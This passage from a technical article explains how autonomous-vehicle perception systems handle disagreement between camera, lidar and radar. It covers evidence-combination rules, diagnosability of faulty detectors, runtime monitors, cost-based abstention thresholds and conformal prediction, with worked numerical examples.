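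The count leaves out false detections, which would add more disagreements on a real road. It also doesn't separate true conflicts from cases where something blocked one sensor's view.

### Combining evidence that conflicts

Dempster–Shafer theory is a way of combining evidence that keeps ignorance separate from doubt. Ordinary probability has to be divided between "pedestrian" and "clear", but this theory also lets a sensor assign some of its weight, called mass, to "unknown", meaning either could be true.

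Suppose the camera's evidence for the pedestrian 45 m ahead has grown stronger. It now assigns a mass of 0.8 to "pedestrian" and 0.2 to "unknown". The lidar assigns 0.7 to "clear" and 0.3 to "unknown". Multiplying each camera mass by each lidar mass gives four products:

| | Lidar: clear (0.7) | Lidar: unknown (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Camera: pedestrian (0.8) | contradiction, 0.56 | pedestrian, 0.24 |
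| Camera: unknown (0.2) | clear, 0.14 | unknown, 0.06 |

The mass that falls on contradictions is the conflict, $K$ = 0.56. In general, for sensors with masses $m_1$ and $m_2$,

$$K=\sum_{B\cap C=\varnothing} m_1(B)\,m_2(C).$$

Dempster's rule discards the contradiction and scales up the rest so that it adds to 1:

$$m(A)=\frac{1}{1-K}\sum_{B\cap C=A} m_1(B)\,m_2(C).$$

Yager's rule leaves the other products as they are and moves the contradictory mass to "unknown". The two rules give very different results:

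| Rule | Pedestrian | Clear | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0.545 | 0.318 | 0.136 |
| Yager | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.62 |

Dempster's rule gives a combined "unknown" of 0.136, which is lower than either sensor's own, so the result looks more certain than its inputs even though the sensors contradict each other. The planner cannot detect that more than half the evidence was contradictory unless it receives $K$ along with the three combined masses.

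The effect gets worse as conflict grows. In a driving version of Lotfi Zadeh's well-known counterexample, the camera assigns 0.99 to "pedestrian" and 0.01 to "debris", while the lidar assigns 0.99 to "signpost" and 0.01 to "debris". Dempster's rule gives "debris" a mass of 1 because it is the only possibility to which both sensors assign any mass, even though each assigns it only 0.01. Yager's rule gives "unknown" a mass of 0.9999.

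A different weakness of Yager's rule is that its result depends on the order of combination. If we add a radar that assigns 0.6 to "pedestrian" and 0.4 to "unknown", "pedestrian" gets 0.61 when the radar comes last and 0.28 when the lidar comes last. A system that uses the rule with more than two sensors should combine them all in one step, which also gives 0.28 here, so that the result doesn't depend on which message arrived first.

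The lidar must assign mass to "clear" only where it has observed free space. If a van blocks its view, the correct lidar masses are 0 for "clear" and 1 for "unknown", so the conflict is zero and the result is the camera's 0.8 and 0.2. Software that instead treats the lack of returns from behind the van as "clear" at 0.7 creates a false conflict of 0.56 and, under Dempster's rule, lowers "pedestrian" from 0.8 to 0.545. If the van blocks only part of the view, halving "clear" to 0.35 and moving the rest to "unknown", for example, gives a conflict of 0.28 and a Dempster result of 0.72 for "pedestrian".

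Both rules also assume that the sources are independent. Two successive lidar frames that each assign 0.7 to "clear" combine to 0.91, which is too high if both have missed a pedestrian for the same reason. $K$ is only a rough measure of disagreement. Two sensors that both split their mass evenly between "pedestrian" and "clear" give $K = 0.5$, even though their reports are identical.

### Fitting one scene to all the reports

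Dempster–Shafer combination needs every sensor to assign mass to the same list of possibilities, but a radar reports distance and speed, while a camera reports an outline and a class. Robinson (2016), in *Sheaves are the canonical data structure for sensor integration*, proposes comparing such reports using a sheaf, a mathematical structure that describes how pieces of local information fit together. Robinson's sheaf specifies which quantities each sensor reports and how to convert a fuller description into a narrower one for comparison.

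Suppose three sensors report a parked van ahead. The lidar places it at 45.0 m, the radar at 45.4 m and the camera at 48.0 m. A scene description such as "a stationary van at 45.5 m" implies what each sensor should have reported. A scene that matched every report exactly would be a global section, meaning a single state of the world consistent with all the data. No such scene exists here because the three distances differ.

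The consistency radius measures how far the data are from that ideal. It is the largest mismatch anywhere in the model:

$$\epsilon=\max_{V\subseteq U} d_V\big(s(V),\,r_{U\to V}(s(U))\big).$$

Here $U$ is a set of quantities, $V$ is a smaller set within it, and $s$ gives the reported values. The function $r$ converts the report on $U$ into one on $V$, and $d_V$ measures the difference. If the fused object list places the van at 45.5 m, the mismatches are 0.5 m for the lidar, 0.1 m for the radar and 2.5 m for the camera. In this simplified model, the consistency radius is 2.5 m.

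Fusion then means finding the single scene closest to all the reports. By Robinson's measure of closeness, that is a van at 46.5 m, which is 1.5 m from both the lidar and camera reports. This compromise obscures which sensor is probably wrong, but the pairwise differences suggest it is the camera. Lidar and radar differ by 0.4 m, while the camera differs from lidar by 3.0 m and from radar by 2.6 m.

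Robinson demonstrated the method on a simulated search for a crashed airliner, using a flight plan, air traffic radar, two radio direction finders and a satellite image. With only small random errors, the consistency radius was 15.7 km. With a 2° bias in one direction finder, it was 11.6 km, so the radius alone did not reveal the fault. The fault was visible in the individual mismatches, because the large ones all involved the biased instrument. When the last recorded velocity was also wrong, the radius rose to 152 km. Fitting one consistent scene reduced the error in the estimated crash position in all three cases, from 16.1 to 2.0 km, from 17.3 to 8.4 km and from 193 to 74 km.

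A large radius does not prove that a sensor is faulty. In teaching slides, Robinson (2024) describes the consistency radius as a measure of the fit between data and model, so an error in the model, such as an outdated calibration, can also make the radius large. The designer also has to choose how to weigh degrees against metres. One sensible choice is to divide each difference by its expected error, as the association gate does.

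Joslyn, Praggastis and colleagues (2019), in *A Sheaf Theoretical Approach to Uncertainty Quantification of Heterogeneous Geolocation Information*, applied the method to field data from tracking black bears in North Carolina. They used a more detailed output, the consistency filtration, which shows which groups of sensors agree as the tolerance for mismatch grows. For the van, lidar and radar agree at a tolerance of 0.4 m, and the camera agrees with them only at 3.0 m. A Kalman filter also recovered the positions and sensor accuracies from the bear data. Once all the data were in one coordinate system, the filter's observation model had the same structure as the sheaf.

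A car already converts most reports to a common frame, so the sheaf would add less there than in a project that mixes satellite fixes, compass bearings and handwritten notes. It would mainly provide a systematic record of where the mismatches are. Das and Rafe propose using sheaves to determine when the fusion of road sensor data is reliable in *A Sheaf-Theoretic Framework for Trustworthy Multi-Sensor Fusion in Roadway Safety*. The airliner and bear studies do not show whether this would help a moving car.

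### Why two detectors cannot identify the faulty one

If a camera detector and a lidar detector disagree, either or both may be wrong. Repeating the comparison gives the same result, so it doesn't show which.

Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, make this limit precise with a result from earlier research on computer processors that test each other. A system is $t$-diagnosable if the test results always identify every faulty unit, provided that no more than $t$ units are faulty. With $n$ units, this requires

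$$n\ge 2t+1,$$

and at least $t$ other units must test each one. (A further condition concerns how the tests are spread across the units.) With two detectors, $t$ is zero, so they cannot reliably identify even one fault. Identifying one fault takes at least three detectors, and identifying two takes at least five.

More units do not help without enough tests between them. Antonante and colleagues describe five processors in a ring, each testing only the next. With more tests, five processors would be enough to identify two faults, but the ring can identify only one fault because only one other processor tests each processor. If processors 1 and 2 both fail, processor 2 may still give a correct result for processor 3. The same results could also have come from processor 1 failing alone.

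With a camera, a lidar and a radar that can all observe the same place, there are three possible comparisons. A single fault produces a distinct pattern:

| Camera–lidar | Camera–radar | Lidar–radar | Single fault that explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differ | Differ | Agree | Camera |
| Differ | Agree | Differ | Lidar |
| Agree | Differ | Differ | Radar |

The pattern that indicates a radar fault also appears when the camera and lidar both miss an animal that the radar detects, so the table is reliable only if no more than one sensor is wrong.

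### Diagnostic graphs

Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, use a diagnostic graph to extend this reasoning to a full perception system. The graph's nodes represent tests and possible faults, such as "the camera's list is missing an object". Lines connect each test to the faults that could make it fail. Software then searches for the faults that best explain the test results.

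In the simplest version, the software looks for the smallest set of faults that fits the results. A probabilistic version also takes into account that some faults are more common than others and that tests are imperfect. Suppose test $z$ detects fault $i$ with probability $p_{d,i}$ and raises a false alarm about it with probability $p_{a,i}$. With $f_i$ equal to 1 if the fault is present and 0 if not,

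$$P(z=\text{pass}\mid f)=\prod_i (1-p_{d,i})^{f_i}(1-p_{a,i})^{1-f_i}.$$

Suppose the camera is wrong 10% of the time and the lidar 2%, independently. One test compares them, with a detection probability of 0.9 and a false-alarm probability of 0.01 for each sensor. If the test detects a conflict, Bayes' rule gives a 71% chance that only the camera is wrong, 13% that only the lidar is wrong, 14% that it is a false alarm, and 2% that both are wrong.

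This breaks the tie, but only by relying on what the engineers assumed beforehand. As long as those assumptions stay fixed, a camera fault is the most likely explanation every time the test fails, even when the lidar is at fault.

Assumptions that vary with the situation work better. Cao and colleagues found that the camera alone detected 16.8% of traffic cones and the lidar alone 14.3%, while for trucks the figures were 2.9% and 24.2%. They used patterns like these to map each sensor's expected reliability at each location, based on distance, direction and the local density of lidar points. Adding the map to four existing fusion networks raised their average precision by 0.1 to 1.3 points, and the network that already adapted most to its inputs gained the least. When they tried to predict from an object's attributes which detectors would find it, the camera-only cases were the hardest. They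 recommend using the rules for those cases as a soft preference.

### Results in the Apollo simulator

Antonante and colleagues tested diagnostic graphs on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in the LGSVL driving simulator. The simulated car had a 128-beam lidar, a radar and cameras. It drove through ten difficult scenes, including an overturned truck and a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle, at different times of day and in rain and fog. The results are from 2022, so they show how the method behaves more than how well current detectors perform.

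Eighteen tests compared the object lists from the camera, lidar, radar and fusion software in pairs. The three tests for each pair checked whether the number of objects differed, whether matched objects were at least 2.5 m apart, and whether their classes differed. The tests covered only the region close to a drivable lane that both sensors could see. An association error could still make two healthy sensors fail a test.

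The number of faults the system could reliably identify depended heavily on the quality of the tests. It was five with perfect tests, three if a test might pass when all the faults it checks are present, and zero if a test might pass whenever any fault is present. Tests of this last kind are the easiest to build.

The table gives the percentage of correct decisions about which faults were present. "Components" are the sensors' detectors and the fusion software, and "object lists" are their outputs.

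| Method | All faults | Object lists | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic graph | 93.3 | 96.7 | 83.0 |
| Fixed ranking of reliability | 92.4 | 94.7 | 85.6 |
| Blame everything in a failed test | 84.9 | 89.1 | 72.1 |

The fixed ranking always blamed the less trusted source, in the order camera, lidar, fusion software, radar. It came within a percentage point of the probabilistic graph overall and was better at identifying faulty components. The high percentages also count absent faults that the method correctly left out. Antonante and colleagues report a precision of 85% and a recall of 67% for the probabilistic graph, so it missed about a third of the faults present.

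Detecting a fault took a simpler method than finding its cause. A rule that raised an alarm whenever any test failed was right 89% of the time. The probabilistic graph was right only 77% of the time, because it sometimes treated a failed test as a false alarm. A car could reasonably use the simple rule to trigger caution and the graph to work out what had failed.

In a separate scene not used in training, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it but the camera did not, and this mismatch raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. At 8.43 m/s, the car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop with firm braking. As the car got closer, the alarm disappeared for a few metres. The deer had left the radar's field of view, and the camera and lidar both missed it, so their object lists agreed.

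### Voting on a test vehicle

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent design that has been used in a real car. The system has two monitors. The Function Monitor compares the object lists of several AI models, and the Anomaly Monitor checks whether the camera image contains something unlike the training data.

To reduce the large number of harmless disagreements, the Function Monitor ignores objects outside a "Safe Zone", an area around the car that grows with speed and follows the steering angle. Inside the zone, it compares the class, distance and size of each object, with tolerances taken from a hazard analysis. A majority of the models must confirm an object before it goes to fusion, and a voter excludes any model that differs too much from the rest. If the Anomaly Monitor raises an alarm, the system switches to a simpler detector that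 groups lidar points into shapes by fixed rules.

Aslam and colleagues tested each monitor separately on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. To test the Function Monitor, they put a box with a picture of a car on it in the vehicle's path. The camera model classified the box as a truck, while the lidar model did not classify it as a vehicle. When the box entered the Safe Zone, the monitor detected the mismatch and triggered an emergency stop.

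In the Anomaly Monitor test, a person lay on the ground in front of the car. The monitor flagged the unfamiliar posture and again triggered a stop. After retraining on the recorded data, the AI model recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised an alarm. The second run repeated the scene used for retraining, so it provides little evidence of how the system would handle other unfamiliar objects.

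These tests show that the monitors can run on a car and stop it, but they do not provide error rates. Aslam and colleagues did not test the switch to the simpler detector. They also could not test the voting, because the car ran only two models, which cannot form a majority when they disagree.

Majority voting also fails when the minority report is correct. If the camera model detects a pedestrian but the lidar and radar models miss them, the vote removes a real person from the fused list. The design raises a safety flag when models disagree, and this flag is essential because the planner would otherwise receive a list without the pedestrian and no warning.

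### Failures that sensors share

Voting works best when detectors fail independently. If three detectors each miss 10% of pedestrians independently, at least two miss the same pedestrian 2.8% of the time, and all three do so 0.1% of the time. Now suppose that half of each detector's misses have a common cause, such as a posture absent from all the training data. Each detector still misses 10%, but the majority is now wrong 5.8% of the time. All three miss the same pedestrian 5% of the time, and checking for disagreement between detectors can't catch those misses.

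Cao and colleagues' figures show this kind of overlap between real detectors. Overall, the camera detector missed 53.6% of the objects and the lidar detector missed 39.8%. If those misses had been independent, the two detectors would have missed the same 21% of objects, but they had 31% in common. Far objects are hard for both detectors, which explains some of the difference but not all of it. Among objects 30 to 50 m away, both detectors missed the same 35%, compared with the 27% expected if the misses were independent.

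Shared training data is one cause. Antonante and colleagues give the example of two classifiers that were trained on similar data and assign the same wrong label, so comparing their outputs cannot reveal the error. Weather, a common clock and a common calibration file can also affect several sensors at once. The rule-based detector in Aslam and colleagues' design avoids errors learned from training data, but it uses lidar, so a lidar fault would affect both the detector and the lidar-based AI model.

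Finding a failure that the detectors share takes evidence other than disagreement between them. The Anomaly Monitor can flag an unfamiliar image even when all the detectors agree. A test across time can detect that a tracked object has vanished without leaving the sensor's view. In the deer example, Antonante and colleagues similarly suggest that the software could have predicted that an animal that had just left the radar's view was unlikely to have disappeared.

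### The dispute over "sensor contention"

Some engineers see disagreement between sensors as a reason to use fewer kinds of sensor. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued in a post on X in August 2025 that lidar and radar reduce safety because when they disagree with the cameras, it is unclear which to trust, a problem he called "sensor contention". Tesla had begun removing radar from its cars in 2021. That year its head of AI, Andrej Karpathy, presented recordings in which a radar return from a bridge over the road had made the older camera-radar system brake unnecessarily.

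Several results support part of this case. When two detectors disagree, the disagreement doesn't reveal which one is wrong. Fusion that relies on a wrong estimate of a sensor's error can be less accurate than the better sensor alone, as in the earlier example of a camera with raindrops on its lens. A noisy extra sensor also produces false alarms, which can trigger needless hard braking and cause a rear-end collision.

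The opposing argument is that a disagreement warns of an error that would otherwise go unnoticed. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives this as a reason to use several sensors, since those that observe the same quantity can check one another. Without radar, the simulated car in the deer scene would still have faced the deer, but with no disagreement to warn it. In Cao and colleagues' data, 22.4% of the objects were found only by the lidar detector. A car that relied only on their camera detector would have missed or misplaced those objects without any warning. That detector is a research model, so the figure does not apply to Tesla's software.

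Musk also said that sensor contention kept the cars of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, off motorways. Waymo's cars combine cameras, lidar and radar, and in November 2025 the company began carrying public passengers on motorways. Disagreement between sensors therefore does not rule out motorway driving, although this does not show that a car with more kinds of sensor is safer.

When sensors disagree, the car doesn't have to choose between them immediately. It can slow down while it gathers more evidence, which requires only detecting the disagreement. But a car that slowed for every disagreement would hardly move. Using only cameras doesn't entirely avoid the problem, because cameras with overlapping views can also disagree, and darkness or glare can affect several of them at once.

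The dispute therefore depends on how often a disagreement in the car's path reveals a real hazard and how often it causes needless braking. Cao and colleagues counted missed objects but not false detections, so their results cannot settle it. A fair test would run the same car with and without the extra sensors and count both kinds of error.

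## Setting the threshold for abstaining

Whether a car should proceed, brake, or slow down while undecided depends on how likely an obstacle is and how serious each kind of mistake would be.

### Thresholds from costs

Suppose that a missed obstacle has a loss of 1000, needless hard braking a loss of 5, and slowing down while undecided a loss of 1. These numbers are illustrative, and only their ratios matter. Let $p$ be the probability that an obstacle is in the car's path, given all the sensor data, including any conflicts between sensors.

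| Action | Cost if there is an obstacle | Cost if the road is clear | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 1000 | 0 | $1000p$ |
| Brake hard | 0 | 5 | $5(1-p)$ |
| Slow while undecided | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The car should take the action with the lowest expected cost. Proceeding is cheaper than slowing when $1000p<1$, so the car proceeds if $p$ is below 0.001. Braking is cheaper than slowing when $5(1-p)<1$, so it brakes if $p$ is above 0.8. In between, it slows. With costs $C_M$ for a miss, $C_F$ for a false alarm and $C_S$ for slowing, the two thresholds are

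$$p_{\text{low}}=\frac{C_S}{C_M},\qquad p_{\text{high}}=1-\frac{C_S}{C_F}.$$

Without the middle option, the car would brake whenever $5(1-p)<1000p$, or when $p$ is above $5/1005$ (about 0.005). It would brake hard even for obstacles that are almost certainly not there, because the only alternative would be to risk a collision.

In the running example, the chance that a pedestrian is present after five empty lidar frames is about 0.05% if the lidar's misses are independent, so the car proceeds. The chance rises to about 7% if we allow for dark clothing, so the car slows.

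This is a version of a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out the basic form, in which either kind of error has a loss of 1, abstaining has a loss of $c$, and the classifier abstains when $p$ is between $c$ and $1-c$. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) extends the rule to unequal losses.

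The example assumes that slowing always avoids the collision. Suppose instead that it fails in a fraction $r$ of the cases with a real obstacle. The expected cost of slowing rises to $1+1000rp$, and the thresholds move:

| Slowing fails | Proceed below | Brake above |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.0010 | 0.80 |
| 1% of the time | 0.0010 | 0.27 |
| 10% of the time | 0.0011 | 0.04 |

The lower threshold hardly changes, but the upper one collapses. At 15 m/s and 45 m from the possible pedestrian, slowing leaves plenty of room to stop later. At 20 m it leaves almost none, since even firm braking takes 18.75 m. The car should therefore brake on weaker evidence as it gets closer. (Slowing also buys time for another look, a benefit that this calculation leaves out.)

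### Getting a usable probability

Chow's rule is optimal if the probabilities are exact, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. But the rule is also optimal with inexact probabilities, as long as the estimate of $p$ is on the correct side of each threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, for example, it makes no difference whether $p$ is 0.88 or 0.96.

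A threshold of 0.001 takes a lot of data to verify. To show with 95% confidence that obstacles are present in fewer than one in 1,000 of the cases where the car would proceed, engineers need about 3,000 independent cases with no obstacle in any of them. Consecutive frames of the same street are not independent, so they don't count as separate cases.

Alternatively, designers can skip the probabilities and choose the raw-score thresholds that minimise the total cost on labelled data. These thresholds are reliable only for similar data.

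Taylor and colleagues tried both approaches for a camera detector that has to keep or drop each box, with no middle option. Their setting $\lambda$ is the number of false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss, and the best rule keeps a box if

$$p\ge\frac{1}{1+\lambda}.$$

The values above give $\lambda = 1000/5 = 200$ and the same threshold of about 0.005. Engineers who instead tune a detector for the best F1 score, a common summary of accuracy, implicitly choose a much lower $\lambda$. In Taylor and colleagues' data, it is about 1.8, which treats missing an object as less than twice as bad as a false alarm.

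A second model estimated $p$, the probability that a box contains a real object, from the detector's outputs for that box. On BDD100K, a large set of driving recordings, the estimates were off by only 0.11 percentage points on average. In real fog they were much too low. Among boxes with an estimated probability near 9.1%, 17% were real objects, so a rule based on those estimates would discard boxes it should keep.

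*Risk-Aware Selective Multimodal Driver Monitoring with Driver-State World Modeling* (Qiu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) also applies unequal error penalties to abstention, but inside the car. Its system uses a camera and physiological sensors to judge whether a driver is under high demand, and it penalises missing that state more than other errors. It can abstain and trigger a precautionary intervention. The rate of unsafe misses fell from 17.37% to about 5%. However, thresholds that worked on validation data drifted for the hardest groups of cases, a problem that also affects road perception.

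### Coverage and selective risk

Selective prediction combines a model with a rule $g$ that equals 1 when the model answers and 0 when it abstains. For $n$ cases with losses $\ell_i$, coverage is the share of cases answered, and selective risk is the average loss on those cases:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i,\qquad \text{selective risk}=\frac{\sum_i g_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i g_i}.$$

Suppose a model gives ten answers, three of them wrong. The table sorts all ten by confidence. Each row shows the coverage and selective risk if the system answers only that case and those above it.

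| Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Right | 10% | 0% |
| 0.97 | Right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.95 | Right | 30% | 0% |
| 0.92 | Right | 40% | 0% |
| 0.90 | Wrong | 50% | 20% |
| 0.85 | Right | 60% | 17% |
| 0.78 | Right | 70% | 14% |
| 0.70 | Wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 0.62 | Right | 90% | 22% |
| 0.55 | Wrong | 100% | 30% |

Plotting the last two columns against each other gives the risk-coverage curve. Abstaining on the three cases with the lowest confidence cuts the error rate from 30% to 14%. Abstaining on two more raises it to 20%, because both of those answers were correct and the remaining error has high confidence. With a perfect ranking, the three errors would have the lowest confidence, and the system could answer the other 70% of cases without an error.

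Selective risk usually counts all errors equally. If the mistake at 0.90 is a missed obstacle and the other two are false alarms, the losses from the earlier example total 1010 at full coverage, 1003 at 70% and 6 at 40%. Abstaining on the first three cases therefore reduces the total loss by less than 1%, even though it greatly lowers the error rate.

Recalibration does not repair a bad ranking, because rescaling every score by the same increasing function leaves their order, and therefore the curve, unchanged. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, traces part of the gap between real and ideal curves to ranking errors that calibration alone cannot fix. Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, found the same in practice with software that marks blood vessels in retinal images. Deferring the right 12% of pixels to a human cut the error rate on the rest by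 55%, but a standard calibration method did not improve the choice of pixels.

Calibration still matters for the cost rule because the rule compares $p$ with fixed numbers. Ranking determines which combinations of risk and coverage are possible, but if $p$ is miscalibrated, a threshold of 0.001 may not produce the intended one.

### Conformal prediction

A risk-coverage curve describes data that engineers already have. Conformal prediction adds a guarantee about new data, provided they resemble the old. It replaces the single most likely answer with a set of answers. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

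1. Set aside $n$ labelled examples that played no part in training.
2. Give each example a score that is high when the model did badly. A common choice is $s_i=-\log p_i(y_i)$, where $p_i(y_i)$ is the probability the model gave to the true class.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate $\alpha$, sort the scores, and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, counting from the smallest, as the threshold $\hat q$.
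4. For a new case, include every class $y$ for which $-\log p(y)\le\hat q$.

With 19 examples and $\alpha$ = 0.1, the threshold is the 18th smallest score. Suppose it is 1.61, which corresponds to a probability of 0.20. If the model gives a new image probabilities of 0.55 for "pedestrian", 0.30 for "signpost" and 0.15 for "cyclist", the prediction set is {pedestrian, signpost}.

The set is guaranteed to contain the truth with probability at least $1-\alpha$ if the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the lowest 18. The guarantee holds for any model, although a bad model produces large sets.

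In conformal prediction, "coverage" means the share of prediction sets that contain the truth, not the share of cases answered. It is measured over all sets together, so the error rate can be higher among the sets on which the car acts. Suppose the car follows the natural rule of committing when a set has one member and abstaining, or making a coarser claim, when it has several. If 8 of 50 one-member sets and 2 of 50 larger sets are wrong, overall coverage is 90%, but the car is wrong 16% of the time when it commits.

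### The dual-threshold method

Kumar, Darabi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Confidence*, add a second threshold for abstaining. They set the conformal threshold as described above. They then choose the abstention threshold $\hat q_{\text{abs}}$ to maximise the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, where a true positive is an abstention on a case that called for one. The system abstains when

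$$-\log p(y)>\hat q_{\text{abs}}.$$

The method was tested on three public datasets, with simulated rain, fog, snow and motion blur added at increasing severity. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet contain photographs, and ModelNet40 contains three-dimensional shapes that stand in for lidar data.

| Dataset | Sensor type | Abstention rate | Coverage of the sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Camera | From 27% to 58% as motion blur worsens | Falls from 92.3% to 77.2% in motion blur |
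| ImageNet | Camera | About 50%, rising to 63.4% in rain | 90.0–91.1% in fog, falling in other conditions |
| ModelNet40 | Lidar | From 13.5% in mild conditions to 46.0% in heavy rain | Above 84.5% |

The system abstains more as conditions get worse, as it should. However, the paper's headline range of 13.5% to 63.4% exaggerates the effect, because the low figure comes from ModelNet40 and the high one from ImageNet. In heavy blur, the prediction sets for CIFAR-100 fell well short of the 90% coverage target.

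These experiments did not test fused driving detections. Each used one sensor type and had the model classify a single image or shape, so none included a camera report that contradicted a lidar report. Kumar and colleagues leave sensor fusion to future work. Their threshold also gives equal weight to the rates of missed and needless abstentions, whereas a driving system would weight them by how serious their consequences are.

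A more basic difficulty is that the abstention rule uses the true label $y$, which is known during calibration but not on the road. Kumar and colleagues do not specify which label to use instead. The obvious substitute is the model's most likely class, which turns the rule into an ordinary confidence threshold in which the system abstains if the highest probability is below $e^{-\hat q_{\text{abs}}}$.

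With this substitution, a threshold chosen on true-label scores triggers less often on the road than it did in calibration, because the most likely class never scores higher than the true one. Suppose the model gives a pedestrian a probability of 0.70 for "signpost" and 0.05 for "pedestrian", and the threshold is 1.5. The true label scores 3.0, so a rule using that score would abstain. The most likely class scores only 0.36, so the rule used on the road reports a signpost. Engineers should choose the threshold again using scores available while driving, such as the highest probability, the size of the prediction set or the margin between the top two classes.

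The paper also does not define which cases should lead to abstention, so its high detection scores (up to 0.995, where 1 is perfect) are hard to interpret. If the evaluation also used true labels at this step, the results would overstate what a car could do.

### When the weather or place changes

The assumption of exchangeability fits driving poorly. Fog lasts for minutes or hours, so a car in fog records a long run of foggy frames rather than a random draw from its calibration data. Taylor and colleagues, for example, chose a single detector threshold to miss no more than 20% of objects across DAWN, a collection of real traffic images in fog, rain, snow and sand. In fog, the detector missed 25.1% of objects, and it exceeded the 20% limit in 98% of 200 random splits of the data.

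Coverage can also exceed the target. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) describes a system that predicts the paths of road users. Its prediction regions were calibrated on low-speed traffic in nuScenes to contain the truth 90% of the time. They did so 89.7% of the time at low speed and 99.8% at high speed. Excess coverage is safe in itself, but it makes the planner avoid larger regions than necessary.

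One remedy is to calibrate the threshold separately for each condition. With a threshold for each type of weather, Taylor and colleagues' detector missed 18.8 to 19.4% of objects on DAWN and produced 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. At night on BDD100K, the same approach met the 20% limit on misses only with 43 to 117 false alarms per image. A guarantee about misses does not limit false alarms, and a planner could do little with a hundred of them in every frame. The car must also know which condition it is in, and the camera-based weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried could not reliably identify fog.

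Recalibrating with local data works for a new place. The path-prediction study also used five scenes absent from training. When half of each scene's data was used for calibration, average coverage on the other half was 90.9%. Recalibration requires labelled recordings from every new place, so a robotaxi service can use it to prepare for its next city, but it cannot help a private car on an unfamiliar road.

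Other methods give more weight to calibration cases that resemble current conditions. Taylor and colleagues note that the resulting guarantee contains a penalty for the remaining difference between old and new data, whose size is unknown in practice. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) uses unlabelled data from the new conditions to correct for the change. The car still has to collect enough of this data before the correction can help, and the first minutes in a fog bank may be the most dangerous.

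A system can also adjust its safety margin to a signal that its sensors measure directly. *SCORE* (Kim and Kim, 2026) does this for drones in caves and smoke. The system estimates visibility from the number of lidar returns, without needing a weather label, and keeps farther from obstacles as visibility drops. The multi-sensor tests were in simulation. The guarantee covers only space that the sensors can observe, because conformal prediction cannot rule out an obstacle that no sensor perceived.

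### Averages that hide rare objects

Even when conditions don't change, the coverage guarantee holds only on average. Suppose a test set contains 950 common objects and 50 wheelchair users. If the prediction sets contain the correct label for 880 of the common objects and 20 of the wheelchair users, overall coverage is 90%, but coverage for wheelchair users is 40%.

Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, explain that the guarantee holds on average across possible calibration sets as well as new cases, so an unlucky calibration set can also leave a system below its target. Guaranteeing the target for every individual case is impossible without further assumptions.

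Calibrating each class separately gives a guarantee for each class, but it requires data that may not exist. For $\alpha$ = 0.1, split conformal prediction needs at least nine examples per class to produce a usable threshold. For $\alpha$ = 0.001, the level in the cost example, it needs at least 999. Collecting 999 examples of wheelchair users is difficult, and collecting that many in fog at night is nearly impossible.

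*Query2Uncertainty* (2026), which calibrates camera and lidar detectors on nuScenes, takes the simpler precaution of capping its threshold at 0.60 to avoid losing predictions for rare classes. Another simpler option is to merge rare classes into a parent class such as "vulnerable road user", which provides more calibration data but hides differences within the group.

### Why detection is harder than classification

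Unlike a classifier, which gives one answer per image, a detector has to determine how many objects there are, where they are and what they are. If its confidence threshold discards the detection of a pedestrian, no later step can abstain on that pedestrian.

Andéol and colleagues therefore calibrate in sequence. They first set the confidence threshold, then a margin around the remaining boxes and a set of possible classes for each. They build on conformal risk control, which replaces "the set misses the truth" with any loss between 0 and a maximum $B$ that shrinks as the output becomes more cautious. For detection, the loss $L_i$ could be the fraction of objects missed in image $i$. Let $\lambda$ be a setting that keeps more boxes as it increases (unrelated to Taylor and colleagues' $\lambda$), and let $\bar L(\lambda)$ be the average loss over the $n$ calibration images. The method chooses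 the smallest $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{n\,\bar L(\lambda)+B}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

Adding $B$ allows for the worst possible result on the new image. With 99 calibration images, $B = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, the calibration losses can total at most 19, an average of about 0.192 per image.

The guarantee's meaning depends on the loss. One of the losses Andéol and colleagues use compares only the number of boxes with the number of objects, so four boxes in the wrong places incur no loss in an image with four cars. Taylor and colleagues instead count an object as found only if a box overlaps it and has the same class.

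The miss rate also depends on whether it is averaged over images or over objects. If a detector misses the only object in one image and one of 19 objects in another, its average miss rate per image is about 53%, but it has missed only 10% of the objects. Andéol and colleagues mainly use the average per image, which gives a lone pedestrian on an empty road more weight than one person in a crowd.

A valid guarantee can still be useless to a planner if the prediction sets contain too many classes. Taylor and colleagues reran Andéol and colleagues' method on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with 80 object classes. The average set contained between 0.75 and 67 classes, depending on how the software matched boxes to objects and built the sets.

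No threshold can recover an object that the detector never proposes. In Taylor and colleagues' tests, the detector missed 11 to 18% of objects this way even with the threshold near zero, so no threshold could have guaranteed a lower miss rate. Many conformal methods calibrate only the boxes that match real objects, so their guarantees do not cover missed objects, as Taylor and colleagues point out. Adding sensors helps only in part, because the detectors for all the sensors can miss the same object.

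### Objects, regions, sensors and frames

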